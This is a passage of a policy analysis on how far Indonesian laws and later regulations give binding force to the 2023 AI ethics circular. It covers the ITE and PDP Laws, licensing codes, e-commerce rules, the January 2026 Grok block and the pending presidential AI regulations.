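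Making the circular binding would not make liability any clearer. The circular requires that someone be able to answer for AI-generated information that reaches the public, but it does not specify whether a model's developer or the bank using it has to pay. The ministry could fix this only by writing new provisions, such as the presumption of liability that the civil society groups proposed.

The lack of risk tiers would also matter more if the rules were binding, since a firm that sorts invoices would have the same legal duties as one that scores borrowers. Business and its critics come closest to agreeing on this complaint, and the government appears to have accepted it. According to MLex, Nezar has said the coming presidential rules will follow a risk-based approach, with extra obligations for higher-risk uses.

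A ministerial regulation would make the ministry the obvious supervisor, at least for private companies. But the circular assigns supervision to the government, providers and users together, and copying that wording into a regulation would not settle the ministry's relations with the other agencies Haryanto named. The draft ethics regulation is not much firmer. Under the version Mondaq describes, the ministry "may" set up a National AI Ethics Forum to help with coordination. The implementing rules that Ramzy M. was trying to amend would go further by letting users take a complaint to a director general, but they were still a draft in September 2026.

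## Whether existing and later laws supplied the missing enforcement

Critics objected that the circular had no penalties, and the ministry replied that other laws did. Nezar Patria had said even before the text was final that the ITE Law and its implementing regulation could already govern AI, according to VOI's *Wamenkominfo*. In late October 2026, almost three years later, Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* still described the government as relying on existing laws such as the ITE Law and the PDP Law. The ministry's reply is fairly convincing for illegal content, such as pornography, but much less so for unfair decisions.

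### The ITE Law

The ITE Law has no specific rules on AI. Lawyers treat an AI system as an "electronic agent", meaning a device within an electronic system, operated by a person, that acts automatically on certain electronic information. According to the law firm SSEK's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia* (2024), the agent's operator is legally responsible for its use unless the user's own negligence caused the loss. A 2019 government regulation adds general principles for operators, such as prudence, security and consumer protection.

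This rule partly answers Rianthi and Kurniawan, who complained that the circular does not settle who is responsible when AI makes a mistake. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer the wrong repayment date, the bank is probably responsible as the operator. But the rule is written for cases where one operator is in charge. The bank may rent the chatbot from a startup that adapted an American company's model, and the rule does not divide responsibility among the three. Fauzan, in a London School of Economics dissertation on digital marketing, similarly objects that the ITE, PDP and Copyright Laws treat technologies as separate tools, whereas AI systems work as parts of larger platforms.

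The ITE Law's criminal provisions generally require intent, so they fit most AI failures poorly. Article 28, as amended by the Republic of Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2024* (2024), punishes anyone who deliberately spreads false information that costs consumers money in an electronic transaction. It would apply to a fraudster who uses a deepfake to sell fake investments, but not to a lender whose chatbot accidentally misquotes an interest rate.

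The ministry's best argument is Article 40A, which Law No. 1 of 2024 added on 2 January, 11 days after Budi Arie presented the circular. The article makes the government responsible for encouraging a fair, accountable, safe and innovative digital ecosystem, and lets it order an electronic system operator to adjust its system or take other specific steps. If the operator disobeys, the government can issue a written warning, impose a fine, suspend the service temporarily or cut off access to it.

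In January 2024 Assegaf Hamzah & Partners reported that a senior ministry official had mentioned this article as an option if companies did not follow the AI ethics requirements. The firm understood that the drafters had deliberately made the wording broad enough to fit any situation.

If the ministry concluded that a recruitment site's model screened out disabled applicants, contrary to the circular's accessibility value, it could order the site to correct the model and fine the site for refusing. The circular would help the ministry explain what "fair" means, so a company could be penalized for conduct that at first breached only the circular.

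Article 40A penalizes companies only for disobeying an order from the ministry. A company can ignore the circular until the ministry notices, and if it then obeys the order, the article imposes no penalty for the harm it has already done. The article doesn't give rejected applicants a right to demand an order. It sets no maximum fine and leaves the details to a government regulation. It also may not cover a consultancy that builds models for clients but runs no electronic service of its own, although the circular addresses such businesses. Public cases in which the ministry used Article 40A to enforce the circular are hard to find.

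### The PDP Law

The PDP Law comes closer to addressing the circular's concern with machines making decisions about people. According to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025), it lets people object to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The PDP Law's provision covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Indonesian text of the circular has no such qualifier in its rule on decisions "concerning humanity", so the PDP Law enforces at most part of that rule and may not cover a decision that an official has signed off.

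The law also has exceptions for national security and defence, law enforcement, research and statistics, state supervision of the financial sector, and the public interest in state administration. A welfare office might rely on the last exception. A private bank could not easily use the financial exception for its own loan decisions, because that exception concerns supervision by the state.

The law's administrative penalties include warnings, orders to stop processing or delete data, and fines of up to 2% of annual revenue. It also sets prison terms for people who deliberately and unlawfully collect, disclose or use someone else's data. However, the administrative penalties need a regulator to impose them, and in January 2025, more than two years after parliament passed the law, Baker McKenzie found that the government had not yet established one. The firm also recorded no guidance or enforcement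 on automated decisions. Evidence that the authority has started work since then is hard to find. Police and prosecutors can still bring criminal cases, but an automated decision such as a loan refusal is rarely a crime.

### Licensing and trade rules

Business licensing offers a more indirect route to enforcement. In April 2021 Johnny G. Plate, Budi Arie's predecessor, signed Kominfo's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Nomor 3 Tahun 2021* (2021), which sets standards for licensed businesses in the ministry's sectors. These include a standard for courier agents and a requirement that KBLI 62015 businesses have an internal AI ethics policy.

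This duty is now in Komdigi's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Republik Indonesia Nomor 15 Tahun 2025*, which took effect on 22 October 2025. Morrison Foerster says that, besides the policy, the regulation requires companies to meet standards for AI and data science skills, tell the public about their technological innovations as far as privacy and other laws allow, and report to the ministry every year on data management, security and governance. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia* also mentions a self-declaration about experts.

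For these businesses, the circular has some binding law behind it. But a company might satisfy the policy requirement by copying the nine values into a two-page document, and outsiders cannot rely on an internal policy. The annual reports are probably more useful because they give the ministry regular information, which the circular did not.

The standard leaves out most companies that use AI. OSS, the government's licensing portal, defines KBLI 62015 as consulting followed by analysis and programming with AI technology. A bank, hospital or online shop does not fall under that code merely because it uses a model. Some companies that make AI products also fall under other codes. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Recalibrating Business Activities under KBLI 2025* places the publishing of AI-based software and the manufacture of unmanned vehicles outside KBLI 62015. A foreign developer with no Indonesian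 business licence has no KBLI code.

The 2025 classification also changed the code for AI programming to KBLI 62194, but by June 2026 the ministry had not amended its regulation to match. The mismatch is untidy because the rule depends on the code number. Still, a company would have a weak argument that the change freed it from the standard, since the activity is the same.

Online shops have had firmer rules since 8 June 2026, when the trade minister's Regulation No. 19 of 2026 took effect. A business that uses AI to generate, display, recommend or promote goods and services must tell consumers so and ensure that AI-generated information is accurate and accountable. Platforms must also have internal AI governance proportionate to the risk, and a way for people to complain about AI-generated information, recommendations, promotions or services, or have them corrected.

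This is the clearest example of a later rule making some of the circular's values binding. It includes labelling, which Nezar used at the launch to illustrate transparency but which the circular's entry on transparency left out. However, another ministry issued the rule, and it applies only to electronic commerce.

### The Grok block

In January 2026 the communications ministry blocked Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, because people were using it to turn uploaded photos into pornographic images. Universitas Gadjah Mada reported that international media described Indonesia as the first country to block it for this reason.

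Making a sexual image of someone from an ordinary photo clearly conflicts with the circular's entry on humanity, one of its listed values, which covers human rights. It probably also conflicts with the entry on personal data. The entry on security applies less clearly because it puts users' rights first, and many of the victims may never have used Grok. Budi Arie had said that the circular applied to foreign platforms, so X had no obvious reason to think it was exempt.

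Article 40 of the ITE Law is the natural statutory basis for the block, though the university's report does not name the legal power used. The article requires the government to prevent the spread of prohibited content, and lets it cut off access to unlawful content and order operators to block or moderate pornography. It fits the block imperfectly because it concerns access to unlawful content, while the ministry blocked a tool that also had harmless uses. Article 27 separately makes it an offence to publish indecent material deliberately and without right, punishable by up to six years in prison and a fine of up to 1 billion rupiah.

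These provisions apply regardless of whether AI made the image or the operator had an ethics policy, so the ministry could have blocked Grok even if Budi Arie had never signed the circular. At most, the circular gave officials a public statement of the values they were defending. An order under Article 40A to change Grok's image feature would have been closer to the circular's purpose than a block, which stopped ordinary uses along with the abuse and did not help people whose images were already circulating.

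Iradat Wirid of the university's Center for Digital Society praised the decision but said the government must establish clear AI safeguards. He thought the public should understand the PDP Law and the Law on Sexual Violence Crimes.

Meutya Hafid, the communications minister, drew a similar conclusion from an earlier block. In 2025 the government stopped World App, which was paying people to let it scan their eyes. She later cited the case as a reason Indonesia needed its own AI regulation, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). The government had acted without such regulation, so the case supports her only if she meant that the rules should have stopped the company before so many people handed over their data.

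### A refusal that breaks no clear rule

The ministry is used to blocking websites. A harder test would be a case in which a motorcycle taxi driver applies to a lending app for money to repair his bike and is rejected by the app's model without explanation. The lender obtained his data lawfully, and the model does not use his religion or ethnicity.

The circular describes the problem fairly well, but its entry on transparency says only that operators "can" tell entitled users how a developer handles data. Its rule against AI making decisions "concerning humanity" might cover the loan refusal, if lending counts. If the lender ignores both provisions, the driver has to seek a remedy outside the circular.

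The ITE Law makes the lender responsible for its electronic agent, but this is little help to the driver unless the refusal was unlawful, and lenders may refuse loans. The licensing standard does not apply to the lender. If an AI programming company built the model, that company must have an ethics policy, but the driver cannot enforce it. In April 2025, the Financial Services Authority issued AI guidance that covers human oversight and accountability. The Authority calls the guidance a minimum benchmark, but it is for banks, and Morrison Foerster classes it with principles and recommendations rather than regulations.

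The PDP Law gives the loan applicant his best chance of challenging the refusal. He could object if no person took part in the decision and if losing the loan affected him significantly, which seems likely when he needs the bike to earn a living. If the lender ignores his objection, he needs a working authority to take his complaint, or the money and patience for a lawsuit. A lender could also get around the right to object by having a clerk approve the model's refusals in batches.

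The remaining option is Article 40A, under which the ministry could order the lender to explain refusals or to let a person review them. The circular would be a reasonable guide to what the order should contain. But the ministry is unlikely to notice one driver's rejection. Nezar's warnings about AI in banking, in October 2026, concerned errors that cause large financial losses or economic chaos, and the driver's rejection may not involve an error.

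### The promised binding rules

The ministry never relied on existing laws alone. Nezar had wanted a ministerial regulation by October 2024, but the plan changed to presidential regulations, which were to be more binding than the circular and apply in all institutions, according to VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*.

Two drafts, one on AI ethics and one on a national roadmap, missed their 2025 target. In late November 2025 they were under discussion at the Ministry of Law, according to VOI's *Deputy Minister Of Communication And Trade Affirms Al Ethics And Regulations*. A parliamentary research brief, DPR (2026), called them a government priority for the coming year. They had reached the State Secretariat by June 2026, and on 27 July the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced that drafting was complete (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry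 of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*, 2026). The next day, Nezar said that other ministries had finished their review and only the president's approval was outstanding, MLex reported.

After that, officials described the regulations as if they were at an earlier stage. In September the government was "preparing" the ethics rules, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026), and at the end of October it was "formulating" both the rules and the roadmap. The wording may just be loose, since a text awaiting signature is in a sense still in preparation. But there was no sign by early December 2026 that President Prabowo Subianto had signed either regulation. The roadmap is meant to run from 2026 to 2029, so most of its first year has already passed. Nezar had defended the short period by saying that AI moves too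 fast for a ten-year policy.

Signing the ethics draft of 27 January 2026 would not supply full enforcement either. In *Indonesian Ethics On Artificial Intelligence*, Putri (2026) found no full licensing or sanctions regime in the draft. It sorts AI into unacceptable, high and low risk. Social scoring that decides who gets certain services is an example of unacceptable risk. High-risk AI includes systems with a significant effect on employment, health or access to finance, so a system deciding the driver's loan would probably qualify. Companies would assess their own systems, and a ministry that received a complaint could forward it to the company for follow-up.

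The draft also gives ministries, institutions and sector actors up to two years to prepare. If the president signed it unchanged in December 2026, the driver might have to wait until the end of 2028 for the new system to work. Even then, his complaint could go back to the lender that rejected him. The implementing rules that civil society groups are trying to amend could improve on this, but they depend on the unsigned regulation.

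In June 2026 Meutya said the ministry was preparing an umbrella regulation and that each sector could write its own rules under it. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on bodies such as the Trade Ministry and the Financial Services Authority. The e-commerce rules show that a sector can act before the umbrella regulation exists, but a sector whose ministry is less interested may have no rules of its own.

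A statute could create penalties that a presidential regulation cannot, but the AI bill is at an early stage. According to Putra, the House commission that proposed it in November 2026 is still finishing bills on cybersecurity and broadcasting, and has left the House's legislative body to judge how urgent the AI bill is.

### Whether companies changed what they do

Direct evidence that the circular changed companies' behaviour is hard to find, and the best available figures count incidents. In a media-monitoring report, EngageMedia (2025) recorded 8 AI incidents in Indonesia before the circular and 96 after it, 74 of them in 2025. The outcomes it lists include the suspension of World App, a court ruling on Google Play's payment system, and two cases still under independent investigation. The Google case was about competition, which the circular's nine values do not cover.

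The increase in reported incidents does not show that the circular failed, because far more Indonesians were using generative AI in 2025 than in 2023, and journalists were probably quicker to report its misuse. Without the circular, the number might have been the same or somewhat higher. But the figures do rule out any claim that the circular and the laws behind it kept reported incidents low.

Heru Sutadi, who runs the Information and Communication Technology Institute, thinks Indonesian AI policy is heading in the right direction. But in September 2026 he said the country still had to put its ethical principles into practice across sectors and strengthen technical standards and AI audits, according to Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026). He was speaking about the roadmap and the ethics guidelines together, so his remarks are only indirect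 evidence about the circular.

Even a survey of company ethics policies could mislead, because an AI programming business may have written its policy to meet the 2021 licensing standard, regardless of the circular. A better test would be to ask banks, hospitals and online platforms, which did not have to meet that standard, whether they adopted a policy after December 2023 and what they changed as a result. The annual reports under Regulation No. 15 will not include this information, because those companies do not have to file them.
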